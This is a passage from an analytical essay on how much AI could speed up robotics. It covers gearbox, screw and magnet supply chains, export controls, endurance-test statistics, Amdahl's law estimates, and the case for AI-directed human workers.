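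Complete new generations of a robot take longer. Tesla showed its first Optimus prototype in September 2022 and the second generation about 15 months later, in December 2023. Figure took 14 months to go from its second humanoid to its third, in October 2025, and Boston Dynamics took 21 months to go from its first electric Atlas to the product version of January 2026. These intervals overstate the length of an iteration cycle, because companies revise individual parts between launches and choose launch dates partly for publicity.

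### Precision gearboxes

An electric motor small enough for an elbow spins too fast and with too little torque, so it needs a gearbox. Many robot joints use a strain wave gear, or harmonic drive. It has a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside, which sits inside a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup. An oval plug inside the cup presses the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. Each time the motor turns the plug once, the cup moves back by two teeth, so a cup with 200 teeth turns once for every 100 turns of the motor.

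The cup bends with every turn and has to survive hundreds of millions of bends. Manufacturers shape it from high-strength steel, harden it and cut very precise teeth, because any looseness becomes an error at the robot's hand. *Sinew*, an essay on robot supply chains from The Body Problem, puts the Japanese group Harmonic Drive's share of the market for these gears at about 85 percent, with plants in Japan, the United States and Germany.

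Harmonic Drive Systems (2026), in its annual securities report, gives an order backlog of ¥21.9 billion and annual sales of ¥59.6 billion. Dividing the first by the second gives about 19 weeks of sales:

| Region of the selling company | Backlog | Annual sales | Backlog in weeks of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥6.5bn | ¥26.6bn | 13 |
| China | ¥0.9bn | ¥4.0bn | 12 |
| North America | ¥6.3bn | ¥12.1bn | 27 |
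| Europe | ¥8.1bn | ¥16.8bn | 25 |

A customer who orders today won't necessarily wait that long, because some buyers ask for delivery at a later date. But the company makes nearly everything to order and warns investors that it may lose business because this takes longer than selling from stock.

The company also says it can't expand quickly because it has to hire production workers near its Japanese factories and depends on suppliers for materials and machines. In the year to March 2026, new machines raised capacity by 3 percent at the subsidiary that makes its bearings but added no capacity at the parent company.

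Expansion is risky as well as slow. Harmonic Drive's sales fell from ¥71.5 billion in the year to March 2023 to ¥55.8 billion the next year, and its operating margin fell from 14.3 percent to 0.2 percent. In 2024 it planned for sales of ¥90 billion by the year to March 2027. It has since replaced that plan with a target of ¥100 billion by the year to March 2031, partly because AI-controlled robots are entering use more slowly than it assumed. *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025) reports that management expected ¥2.5 billion of humanoid-related orders in the year to March 2026. Its earlier goal was ¥10 billion of humanoid sales in the year to March 2027. A supplier with that experience will want firm orders before it builds another factory.

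These figures are also evidence against a general gearbox shortage. Since the company recently sold 20 percent more than it does now, it probably has some spare capacity. But Harper names gearbox lead times, actuators and magnets as the constraints on a production line in Foshan, China, that has been assembling one humanoid every 30 minutes since March 2026. Both accounts could be right, because a factory that needs thousands of identical gearboxes a month can run short while a laboratory that needs thirty gets them easily.

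Competition and new designs may ease the constraint. The Chinese company Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of China's market since 2018, according to The Body Problem. In September 2026, Harmonic Drive agreed to develop a resin strain wave gear with another Japanese company, according to an announcement listed by Daiwa Investor Relations. Moulded resin could be quicker to produce than machined steel, but the partners must still find out how long it lasts.

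### Roller screws and bearings

A humanoid's legs often use linear actuators, in which a planetary roller screw converts the motor's rotation into a push in a straight line. Several threaded rollers sit between a central screw and a surrounding nut and spread the load over many points of contact, so the screw can take more force than a ball screw of the same size. The threads of all these parts have to match closely. Manufacturers harden the steel and then grind the threads on specialised machines, which have their own lead times.

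Few companies can do this in volume. Holistic News' *The Great Game for a Small Screw* reports that Shanghai Beite Technology, which had until then made car parts, announced a $260 million factory for these screws in October 2024. In February 2026, five Chinese suppliers of parts for Tesla's Optimus, including Beite, got Thai approval to build component factories in Thailand. The Body Problem cites a US congressional commission's November 2025 finding that China still imported about 90 percent of its ball screws, the older type, mostly from Japan and Europe.

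Bearings need similar hardening and grinding. Robot joints often use a crossed-roller bearing, in which neighbouring rollers lie at right angles to each other so that one thin ring can take loads from several directions. Production is more spread out than for gearboxes. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of the precision bearing supply at 40 percent, Japan's at 25 percent and Germany's at 20 percent, so a buyer who can't get bearings from one country has a reasonable chance of getting them from another.

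### Motors, magnets and export controls

That is not true of motor magnets, where McKinsey puts China's share at 90 percent. The strongest permanent magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. A factory melts the alloy, mills it to a fine powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field to align the grains, and bakes it into a solid block. It then cuts, coats and magnetises the pieces. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help the magnet keep its strength when the motor gets hot. A new supplier outside China therefore needs a source of these metals, a plant to separate them and a magnet factory.

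In April 2025, China began to require export licences for several of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Elon Musk said that month that the rule was affecting production of Optimus. China Money Network's *China's Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (2026) reports that a humanoid has about 30 motors and that a pause in Chinese controls runs until January 2027. It also reports that magnet exports fell 21 percent despite the pause. The article promotes a company that hopes to sell magnets made outside China, so it may overemphasise the danger.

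Governments have since extended the dispute to robots themselves. Stan (2026), in *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*, relays a New York Times report from July that China was threatening to respond to a US ban on Chinese robot imports, with rare earths as one possible means. On 30 November, China announced licences for legged robots and related items, starting on 29 December. Stan (2026), in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, sets out the details:

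- The hardware rule covers robots that pass any of several thresholds, such as a weight of 80 kilograms with the battery or a speed of 20 kilometres an hour. It leaves out most two-legged robots.
- It also covers joints made for controlled robots if they produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram.
- The software and technology rules apply to every type of legged robot. They cover simulation tools, systems for collecting data and training AI, and know-how for dexterous hands, with an exemption for motion control used in basic research.

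So a Chinese company can still export most humanoids without a licence, but may need one to share what it knows about their hands. The delay depends on how officials handle licence requests. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's promise to approve applications that meet the requirements.

Export controls on magnets probably threaten production more than research. A laboratory that builds ten humanoids with 30 motors each needs 300 motors, which it can stockpile. A factory planning 10,000 humanoids needs 300,000, and one refused export licence could halt its production.

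A typical force sensor for a robot's wrist is a small metal frame with strain gauges, thin foils whose electrical resistance changes when they stretch. Technicians bond the gauges in place and calibrate each finished sensor by loading it in several directions. A larger factory could automate much of this work. Developers are still working out which material to use for skin-like touch sensors that cover a whole hand.

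### The case that prototyping becomes the limit

Inference Magazine's article argues that even ideal training methods and realistic simulations would not let today's robot hands do all human work. Better hands need new sensors and actuators, which in turn need new materials. AI can suggest materials and predict their behaviour, but it needs measurements to train its models and narrow the search. AI therefore reduces the number of iterations without eliminating them, and the speed of making and testing prototypes comes to limit progress.

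The article takes its examples from the Robot Dexterity programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme's premise, stated in ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*, is that robot bodies have not kept pace with computing. Three of the projects illustrate the work.

**Electronic skin.** A University of Cambridge group led by Tawfique Hasan is developing a skin that measures temperature and force in three dimensions. Its base material changes conductivity with pressure. An AI could work out where to put thousands of sensing points so that the wires fit and the skin still bends. It is harder to calculate whether the readings will drift after the skin has rubbed against cardboard for a month.

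**Electrically driven elastomers.** A company called Pliantics is working on a rubbery film that contracts like a muscle when it receives a voltage. The film has an electrode on each side, and the two attract each other and squeeze it with a pressure of

p = ε(V/d)²

where V is the voltage, d the thickness of the film, and ε a property of the material. With a typical ε of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre, a film 50 micrometres thick needs 2,500 volts to produce 66 kilopascals, roughly two-thirds of atmospheric pressure. A film 10 micrometres thick needs only 500 volts. The designer's task is therefore easy to state, but a thinner film is more likely to have a weak spot that lets a spark through, and somebody has to learn how to make large areas of it without one.

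Artimus Robotics and the University of Bristol use soft, liquid-filled pouches as muscles. A voltage pulls electrodes together at one end of the pouch, which pushes the liquid to the other end. The pouch changes shape and pulls on a load. Their three-year project is meant to end with a hand that other researchers can test.

Ordinary motors leave room for improvement because small ones produce little torque. Halving a motor's length and width cuts its torque to about an eighth, so a finger-sized motor has to spin fast, run hot and use a gearbox.

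There are few results so far. ARIA published its *Robot Dexterity Call for proposals* (2024) in July 2024, and Shadow Robot Company (2025) announced its £11 million award for two robot-hand projects the following May. ARIA now lists 25 of its 26 teams as active and one, which was developing braided air-powered muscles, as closed. It gives no reason for the closure and no performance figures. The agency has raised the budget from £52 million, the figure the University of Bristol reported at the start, to £94 million to turn the components into complete systems that work outside the laboratory.

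About ten months passed between the call and Shadow's announcement. That delay came from writing, judging and negotiating proposals, a process that AI could shorten and a rich company could skip. A three-year plan also reflects the size of the grant and the team, so it is a poor guide to how fast the work could go.

Inference Magazine is right that new materials need physical trials, but it doesn't estimate how many are needed or how long they would take. If AI cut the number of prototypes from fifty to five, progress would be about ten times faster, even though prototyping would still be the limit. The argument is also weaker for work that simple grippers can do. ARIA itself seems to expect software to help, since it funds several projects on simulation and automated design.

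### How long an endurance test has to last

A designer can measure a joint's strength in a minute, but has to wait to see how it wears. The simplest calculation assumes that joints fail at random, at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that joints run for a combined T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, testers need this chance to be at most 5 percent, so

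T ≈ 3/λ

To show that a joint fails no more than once in 5,000 hours on average, engineers need 15,000 joint-hours of testing without a failure. Twenty joints running continuously would reach that total in 750 hours, or about a month.

That is a modest standard for a humanoid, because a robot with 30 such joints would have a joint failure every 167 hours on average. For the whole robot to average 5,000 hours between joint failures, each joint has to average 150,000 hours, and the test grows to 450,000 joint-hours. Running 100 joints continuously, the test would take over six months.

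According to the formula, 1,500 joints running for ten hours are as good as 20 joints running for 750. For a gearbox this is wrong, because teeth that are fine after ten hours may be worn out after 1,000. Engineers therefore often use the Weibull distribution, in which the share of joints that survive to time t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

Here η sets the typical lifetime and β describes how failures change with age. With β at 1, the failure rate is constant. With β at 3, it rises steeply as the parts wear. Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of joints survive 2,000 hours, about a year of eight-hour working days. If β is 3 and no joint fails, they need:

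| Running time per joint | Days of nonstop running | Joints needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 83 | 29 |
| 1,000 hours | 42 | 228 |
| 500 hours | 21 | 1,820 |

Each time testers halve the test time, they need eight times as many joints. They also need to know β, which they can learn for a new design only by running some joints until they break.

Accelerated life testing can shorten durability tests by running parts under harsher conditions. The life of a ball bearing is roughly proportional to 1/P³, where P is the load, so doubling the load ages the bearing about eight times as fast. At that rate, 29 joints could each go through the equivalent of 2,000 hours of use in 250 hours, or just over ten days. Heat, vibration and dust can speed up other kinds of damage.

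The harsher test has to cause the same kind of failure as normal use. Too much load can make gear teeth jump or break when they would otherwise have worn smoothly, and too much heat can ruin a grease that would have lasted for years. Some damage, such as rubber hardening or metal corroding, also depends on calendar time.

New materials are the hardest case because nobody has established how their life depends on load. If an artificial muscle follows a square law instead of a cube law, doubling the load ages it only four times as fast, not eight. The ten-day test then represents 1,000 hours of normal use, half of what the designers believe. To find the exponent, they have to test samples at several loads, including some close to normal use, where samples wear out slowly.

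AI could get more information from each test. For example, it might predict a gearbox's failure from how quickly play develops in the first few hundred hours. This would work best for familiar gearboxes, with thousands of earlier tests to learn from. Wear often starts quickly, slows down and then speeds up again near the end of a part's life, so early trends can be misleading for unfamiliar parts.

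### Ways to shorten the wait

Much of the delay so far comes from queues and limited budgets. A developer who expected enormous profits from better robots, or a government that wanted them urgently, could avoid some of it by spending more.

Prototypes need very few parts. The Body Problem gives the capacity of Harmonic Drive's Ariake plant as 220,000 gearboxes a month, so the 29 in the endurance test equal about six minutes of output. A customer willing to pay for priority should not have to wait 13 weeks for a standard model, and could also keep a few of every common size in a storeroom. An AI could design whole robots around the parts in stock, as Fay and colleagues did with robot hands. The robot would be slightly worse, but that may not matter if the aim is to find out whether a new wrist layout works.

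Companies can also make parts themselves. Figure designs its own actuators, motors, sensors and batteries. It assembles its core technology at its California factory, which can produce 12,000 robots a year. Musk has said that Tesla has to manufacture "very deep into the supply chain" because suppliers for humanoids don't exist. A team with its own machine tools can cut a housing the night after drawing it. Strain wave gears and ground screws are still hard to make in-house, because they need specialised machines and people who know how to run them.

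Building several versions at once saves the most time when each round is long. If a new joint has a one-in-five chance of passing its endurance test, a team that tries one design at a time will need five rounds on average, or about two years and eight months at 28 weeks each. A team that builds ten different designs together has an 89 percent chance that at least one passes in the first round. This assumes that the designs fail independently, which they would not if, for example, they all used the same faulty seal.

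Most revisions don't need a full endurance test. A laboratory can compare twenty fingertip shapes in a week without wearing any of them out, and can start on the next hand while still testing the last one. Long tests matter when a company is about to commit to tooling, or when the revision uses a new material that might not last.

Wartime production is the usual precedent for what urgency can achieve. North American Aviation finished the first airframe of the P-51 Mustang 102 days after signing the contract in May 1940. The engine, which came from another company, arrived later and delayed the first flight until October. The long-range version with a better engine didn't enter combat until December 1943. American shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about 230 days to about 42, using welding and large prefabricated sections.

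The Liberty ships also show that time saved in production can be lost later to faults. Some of the welded hulls cracked in cold seas, and a few broke in two, because the steel became brittle at low temperatures and the square corners of the hatches concentrated the stress. Engineers strengthened the design after these faults appeared in service. Robot makers could take a similar risk, with much milder consequences, by selling early machines for undemanding jobs and learning from the breakdowns. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would log 8,000 robot-hours daily, although faults that develop with age would take just as long to appear.

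## Estimating the overall speed-up

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers improving a robot hand spend eight weeks designing each revision and 18 weeks buying, building and testing. If AI makes the design work 20 times faster, the eight weeks shrink to 0.4. The whole revision then takes 18.4 weeks instead of 26, so the engineers finish only 1.4 times as fast.

The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

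S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where S is the overall speed-up, p the share of project time that AI speeds up, and s how many times faster that share becomes. Here p is 8/26, or about 31 percent. However large s gets, S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.44 in this example. One reader of Forethought's report on the industrial explosion complained that it ignored this law altogether.

A project usually takes several revisions, and AI may change how many. If the hand needs six, the engineers take 156 weeks, or three years. If AI chooses the changes so well that two revisions are enough, and also makes design work 20 times faster, they take about 37 weeks, which is 4.2 times as fast. Most of that gain comes from needing fewer revisions. Going from six to two would make the project three times as fast even if design took as long as before, whereas faster design alone would make it only 1.4 times as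 fast. The sceptics' conclusion that automated research mainly shortens the thinking between trials therefore depends on the number of trials staying about the same.

### What extra robots add

Laboratories can also run trials side by side. In a simple model, research speed grows as R^λ, where R is the number of robots. In a search where every trial has the same small, independent chance of success, λ is near 1, so doubling the number of robots nearly doubles the speed. If each trial has to build on the last result, λ is near 0 and extra robots barely help.

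When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight, Push-T research became about 2.5 times as fast and pin insertion research about 2.25 times as fast. Since ln 2.5 / ln 8 is 0.44 and ln 2.25 / ln 8 is 0.39, λ was roughly 0.4. If λ stayed at 0.4 for larger fleets, making the research ten times as fast would take about 316 robots, and making it a hundred times as fast would take 100,000.

Two tasks are far too few to support such an extrapolation. The fleets had one, four or eight robots, and the published times are rounded. The single robot took "more than 1.5 hours" to learn pin insertion. If it actually took two hours, λ for that task was 0.53. Better software might help agents share their results more efficiently, but a fleet of 300 might also waste more time than a fleet of eight. Neither task required making new hardware, so the results don't show what a laboratory would gain by building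 eight different hands at once.

### Fast and slow work

Applying Amdahl's law to robotics as a whole requires a value for p. The founders of Safe Robotics, writing in SoTA Letters, offer a rough guide by dividing the field's work into activities that move at the speed of software and those that move at physical speed.

| Activity | The founders' view | What could speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Designing parts | Mostly slow, but getting faster | Coding agents that write parts as programs |
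| Setting up and maintaining robots | Slow, and will stay slow | Spare robots and more reliable parts |
| Training models | Fast, but needs data, chips and expertise | More efficient training methods |
| Collecting data | Slow | Simulation and world models |
| Reinforcement learning on robots | Slow, and about to become the main constraint | Larger fleets and automatic resets |

The founders, who plan to sell robot time, don't estimate how many hours each activity takes, so their list doesn't give a value for p.

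Their own plan suggests that the slow activities could become much faster without any advance in AI. They want to cut the wait for a physical test of a new policy from days or weeks to hours. Suppose a team spends half a day writing each new version and then waits a week for the result. If the wait fell to four hours, the team would get through versions 11 times as fast.

The founders also doubt that better robots help to make the next generation, and compare robots to airliners. They are right that a robot doesn't design its successor, but building and testing the successor is physical work, which robots can increasingly do. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robot arms already help to manufacture other robots, and they expect capable humanoids to help build factories too. Xiao and colleagues' robots already reset their own trials during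 testing. The comparison with airliners is also imperfect, since Airbus uses its own cargo planes to fly wings between its factories.

Amdahl's law also shows how much this feedback could matter. If robots took over a tenth of the work of making and testing robots, and did it instantly, the whole process would be only 1.1 times as fast. If they took over nine-tenths, it would be ten times as fast. The founders' claim is therefore fairly accurate now, while robots do little of this work, but it would be badly wrong once they could do nearly all of it. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Their argument concerns future machines that can reproduce themselves without human workers.

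### The case for a large speed-up

Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a podcast interview, contains one of the most complete arguments for fast progress. Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, starts with the tens of millions of advanced AI chips that factories make each year. If each chip ran an AI that did the work of 40 of today's researchers and engineers, the workforce improving AI would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

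Shulman expects AI software to improve first, because a better program can run at once on every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only after a factory has made the chips. In his account, the time software takes to double in efficiency falls from eight months to four, then two, then one. The AIs then work on self-driving cars and robots by improving the algorithms, testing them in simulation, and running many machines in parallel if they need more data. He thinks they may need little, because people learn to drive without much.

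He accepts that robot hands are scarce. But he thinks they are expensive partly because companies make so few, and that companies make so few partly because they lack the software to control the hands. Good control software would create enough demand to pay for mass production.

A workforce of 400 million would be 10,000 times as large as one of 40,000, but it could not by itself raise the overall gain for the robot hand above the limit of 1.44. The same limit applies to faster thinking. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, assumes AIs that think about 200 times as fast as people. In the robot hand example, increasing the factor from 20 to 200 raises the overall gain only from 1.41 to 1.44.

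The best reply is that these AIs would keep thinking during the physical work. While engineers spent 18 weeks building and testing one hand, an AI that thought 200 times as fast would have the equivalent of 69 years to plan the next. It could go through all the logs from earlier hands, simulate thousands of alternatives and look for faults the engineers had not considered. If that meant fewer revisions, the project could go much faster than the single-revision limit suggests.

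In *AI 2027*, AI-run economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, within about a year of superintelligence arriving. Factories in the scenario switch to new products about five times as fast as they did in the Second World War. *AI 2027* describes this as a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

Denain and Rivière's figures show how ambitious that is. Wartime demand raised the growth of American fighter production from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more in the West. However, they assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, so their study can't show how quickly superintelligent managers could do it.

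Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes obstacles that slow AI research, such as limited computing power, from those that slow automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. In the scenario, smarter researchers compensate for limited computing power by using it more efficiently. The equivalent in robotics would be smarter researchers learning more from each physical trial.

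### Learning more from each trial

Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report with Rose Hadshar, has suggested that a superintelligence might learn about ten times as much as people do from each experiment and from each robot produced. He offered the number as an intuition, and nobody has measured it.

He also expects the gain to happen only once. On an experience curve, the cost of a product falls by the same fraction every time total production doubles. If an AI learned ten times as much from each robot, the effect would be the same as if factories had already made ten times as many robots, which is 3.3 doublings. Forethought cites evidence that hardware industries need 1 to 2.5 doublings to halve their costs. Robots would therefore become 2.5 to 10 times cheaper to make, and after that their cost would fall along the same curve as before.

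A reader of the report disagreed, arguing that the curve itself should be steeper for a superintelligence. In the reader's example, engineers who understand the physics can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while people who rely on trial and error might need a thousand attempts. If robot design is like that, the AI's advantage would be largest on the hardest projects.

Current systems give mixed evidence. The agents in *RoboBuilder* learned a lot from videos of failures, but two of the three fixes that Ambi Robotics' agents proposed made the company's robots slower.

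Better learning can also only help so much, because the project needs at least one physical revision. An AI that learned ten times as much could reduce six revisions to one, but not to 0.6. The hand project would then take 18.4 weeks instead of 156, which is 8.5 times as fast.

One fault can also hide another. If a robot hand's motor burns out in the first week of a test, the test won't reveal that the tendons would fray in the tenth, however well an AI analyzes the broken hand. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by testing the tendons separately with a stronger motor, but not when the fault comes from how the parts work together, for example if heat from the motor weakens the tendons.

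### Robots that seemed nearly ready

In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Timothy B. Lee (2025) bases his case for slow progress on earlier robots. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless taxi service. Lee recalls believing at the time that large-scale commercial use was close, and he compares the mood in today's AI industry to the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018.

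In his conversation with Cotra, Lee adds that Waymo's software was already handling 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago. Observers tried to work out from this when it would reach 99.99 percent, but couldn't. Lee expects something similar with humanoids. He thinks that even after somebody builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

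Going from 99 to 99.99 percent reliability is slow partly because failures become harder to find. At 99 percent, testers see a failure about once in 100 attempts, and at 99.99 percent, about once in 10,000. So they need about 100 times as many attempts to find the next fault, and as many again to check that they have fixed it. Brooks argues more broadly that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

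Another reader of Forethought's report gave the strongest answer to the self-driving example. The reader argued that if human-level AI existed today, Tesla's cars could already drive themselves, because they are limited by AI, not by the number of cars. On this view, the long delay is weak evidence about how quickly people would solve the problem with human-level AI, since they have been working without it. This is a good reply for cars, because ordinary people drive them safely with the existing steering and brakes.

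It works less well for Starship's delivery robots, which needed no great advance in AI. But Lee partly blames their slow spread on thin profits, which limit sales more than they limit research, so this example is better evidence of how quickly companies adopt robots than of how quickly engineers could improve them. That leaves Lee's argument about reliability. An AI with human-level driving skill still couldn't identify which bearing in a new robot tends to fail after 3,000 hours, unless it had records from similar bearings or somebody had run the robot for that long.

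Lee could also be right about household robots but wrong about factory ones. He expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest, such as bringing parts to a robot or repairing it. A robot that works next to a person doesn't need 99.99 percent reliability, so its developers could stop testing much sooner.

### How fast robots and AI have been improving

Forethought also compares past rates of improvement in robotics and AI. It estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Gains in chips and algorithms multiply, so together they double AI's efficiency about every eight months.

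| | Time to double | Improvement over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, slow estimate | 4 years | 6-fold |
| Robots, fast estimate | 1 year | 1,000-fold |
| AI chips | 2 years | 32-fold |
| AI algorithms | 1 year | 1,000-fold |
| AI chips and algorithms together | 8 months | 33,000-fold |

The range for how fast robots improve is too wide to be very useful. At the fast end, robots improve faster than chips, so AI improves faster than robots only because of progress in algorithms.

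The robot figures are also based on costs. Forethought took them from Goldman Sachs, which estimated that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 percent a year, after forecasting falls of only 15 to 20 percent. A robot hand that costs half as much is useful, but no more dexterous. All of these rates also reflect how many people have worked on each problem, so they don't show how much faster robotics would progress with a vast supply of AI researchers. A field that has had less research effort might have more easy improvements left.

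### Turning ten years into one, three or eight

The assumptions matter more than the historical rates, as a longer version of the invented example shows. Suppose ten years of progress at today's pace consists of 20 consecutive revisions, each with eight weeks of design and 18 weeks of physical work.

| Case | Design per revision | Physical work per revision | Revisions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
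| Today's pace | 8 weeks | 18 weeks | 20 | 10 years |
| Slow | 2.7 weeks | 18 weeks | 20 | About 8 years |
| Middle | 0.4 weeks | 18 weeks | 8 | About 3 years |
| Fast | 0.4 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 | 1 year |

In the slow case, AI makes design only three times as fast, perhaps because people still check every drawing, and it chooses what to test no better than today's engineers. Even instant design would still leave a total of about seven years.

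In the middle case, suppliers and laboratories work as they do now, but the AI learns 2.5 times as much from each revision. In the fast case, it learns four times as much, and the laboratory also shortens the physical work by keeping parts in stock and testing them under harsher conditions. Parallel trials could replace some of the extra learning. With λ at 0.4, a laboratory would need 32 robots to make its research four times as fast.

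Davidson's factor of ten would give a larger speed-up than even the fast case. It would cut 20 revisions to two, so ten years of progress would take 37 weeks even with no improvement in the physical work. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how much an AI can learn from one trial.

The slow case seems too pessimistic for an AI that can do research, because it assumes no improvement in the choice of experiments. The fast case is plausible for new control policies on existing arms, where a trial takes minutes and simulation can screen out many bad ideas. The middle case seems more likely for new hands, because they involve unfamiliar materials and wear that takes a long time to appear. If a single part had to age for a year before anyone could trust it, and that test began only after the last revision, the fast case would stretch to nearly two years.

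## The case for human workers directed by AI

In the middle case above, ten years of progress on robot hands would still take about three years, and factories would then have to make the new hands in large numbers. Billions of people already have hands that are good enough. With AI-directed human labour, AI would work out how to do physical tasks and people would carry them out until robots caught up.

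Suppose a pump in a food factory starts to leak, and the only person there is a cleaner who has never repaired one. She puts on a headset with a camera, a microphone and an earpiece. The repair might go like this:

1. The AI reads the model number on the pump and looks up the manual.
2. It tells the cleaner to switch off the power and close two valves, then checks in the camera image that she has closed the right ones.
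3. It asks her to undo four bolts. One won't turn, so she says so, and the AI sends her to fetch a longer wrench.
4. She holds the worn seal up to the camera. The AI identifies it and tells her which shelf the spare is on.
5. She fits the new seal and restarts the pump, while the AI listens for the sound of a bad bearing.

The cleaner supplies the balance, touch and quick control of force that robots lack. A model that needs a few seconds for each decision is too slow to keep a robot upright, but quick enough to tell someone which bolt to undo. But the AI can't feel what the cleaner feels, so she may strip the thread when it tells her to tighten a bolt until it is snug. A torque wrench solves that problem for bolts, but not for kneading dough or stitching a wound.

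In Forethought's report on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI direction to improve more than individual jobs. An AI that watched every worker in a factory could find ways to improve the whole process, and it could coordinate many people on a complicated project by changing the plan as they worked.

### Shulman's argument

In 2023, Carl Shulman argued for having AI direct human workers when Patel asked him whether existing robots were dexterous enough for the physical work an AI would need. He replied that with so much AI available, workers would be "more valuable for their hands than their heads". He said that even in an advanced factory, people spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. If an AI did that, someone with no training could do the job with a smartphone on a headset, and the world already has billions of smartphones.

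Shulman guesses that hand movements make up about 10 percent of the work in a rich country, so moving people out of offices could expand manual labour about tenfold. He also thinks output could rise five- or tenfold if AI coaching brought workers everywhere up to rich-country productivity, since the world's average income is about $10,000 a year and skilled workers in rich countries earn $100,000 or more. He calls this a naive view because it ignores the time needed to build tools for all these workers.

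The 10 percent figure is plausible for the United States. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) put the share of American workers in blue-collar production and manual jobs at 20 percent, down from nearly half in 1960. If those workers' hands are busy half the time, hand movements take up 10 percent of all working time. But a tenfold increase would bring that to 100 percent, so everyone who now works in an office or classroom would have to switch to manual work.

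### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar total by multiplying three factors to get 12, which they round to about 10 because each factor is so uncertain.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | Differences in output between workers in the same firm, and in pay |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 | Differences in productivity between firms |
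| More manual workers | About 2 | A guess about how many office workers would switch |

Directions from an AI could make human workers more productive. One study of mostly manual jobs found that the standard deviation of output was about a fifth of the average, so a worker three standard deviations above the average would produce 1.6 times as much as the average worker. Another study gives a figure of 1.9. To achieve such gains, the AI would have to bring ordinary workers up to a standard that only about one in 740 reaches today, if output follows a normal distribution. An AI could pass on the knowledge that gives the best workers part of their advantage, but it can't use an earpiece to supply the strength, speed and practised movement that make up the rest.

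Davidson and Hadshar also cite the pay of American labourers, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour, but pay is a poor measure of physical productivity. A barber in Zurich earns far more than one in Mumbai for much the same haircut. Equipment matters too. Syverson (2010) explains in *What Determines Productivity?* that two producers with the same technology can differ greatly in output per worker if one uses much more capital. Someone with an excavator moves more earth in an hour than someone with a shovel, and coaching cannot close that gap. This objection applies even more strongly to Shulman's comparison of incomes around the world.

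**Better-run organisations.** The evidence here is stronger, because it compares plants that use the same measured amounts of labour, equipment and materials. Syverson found that an American plant at the 90th percentile of its industry made 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th. The lead tends to last from year to year, so it isn't mostly luck. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI could raise a typical firm's productivity by two standard deviations. They chose two instead of three because AI can't quickly replace a firm's equipment.

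The threefold gain looks high for American factories. If the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution, the 90th percentile is 2.56 standard deviations above the 10th, which makes it possible to convert the published ratios:

| Plants compared | 90th percentile relative to 10th | Gain from two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| American factories, Syverson's figure | 1.92 | 1.7 times |
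| American factories, newer official statistics | 2.9 | 2.3 times |
| Factories in China and India | Over 5 | Over 3.5 times |

The newer American figure comes from *Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity* (Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The figure for China and India comes from an older study that Syverson cites, and it suggests that better management could achieve more in poorer countries. All these ratios describe what economists can't explain with the inputs they measured, which includes management but also local competition, better materials and the prices a firm can charge.

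**More manual workers.** Davidson and Hadshar say the gain from moving more people into manual work "could easily be another 2X", but they cite no data. In the United States, where 20 percent do manual work, doubling that share would mean moving a quarter of everyone else. Poorer countries have fewer office workers to move. Where 60 percent of people already do manual work, moving all the others would increase the number of manual workers only 1.7-fold. One reader of the report suggested moving subsistence farmers into factories and giving the farms tractors, but also expected many office workers to choose unemployment benefits over manual work.

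### Overlapping gains

Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent. If well-run firms produce more partly because they employ better workers, the estimate counts part of that gain twice. In the extreme case, if the figure for firms already included the whole gain from better workers, the estimate would fall from 12 to 6.

Blackwood and colleagues linked productivity records for American factories to records of the jobs people did there, to see whether those jobs helped explain why some factories were more productive than others. Simply adjusting each factory's working hours for skill did not shrink the spread in productivity. In a more flexible comparison, differences in occupations, tasks and skills accounted for a substantial part of the spread. The connection was strongest at the extremes, where the factories with the most skilled mix of jobs were much more productive. These are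 correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a factory changed its staff.

The more productive factories also tended to have more engineers and scientists and a smaller share of production workers. AI might easily copy that part of their advantage by doing the engineering itself. But coaching the production workers would then add less than the estimate assumes.

### Extra workers need machines

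A second driver adds nothing to a factory's output if there is only one forklift. Economists often represent this with a Cobb–Douglas production function:

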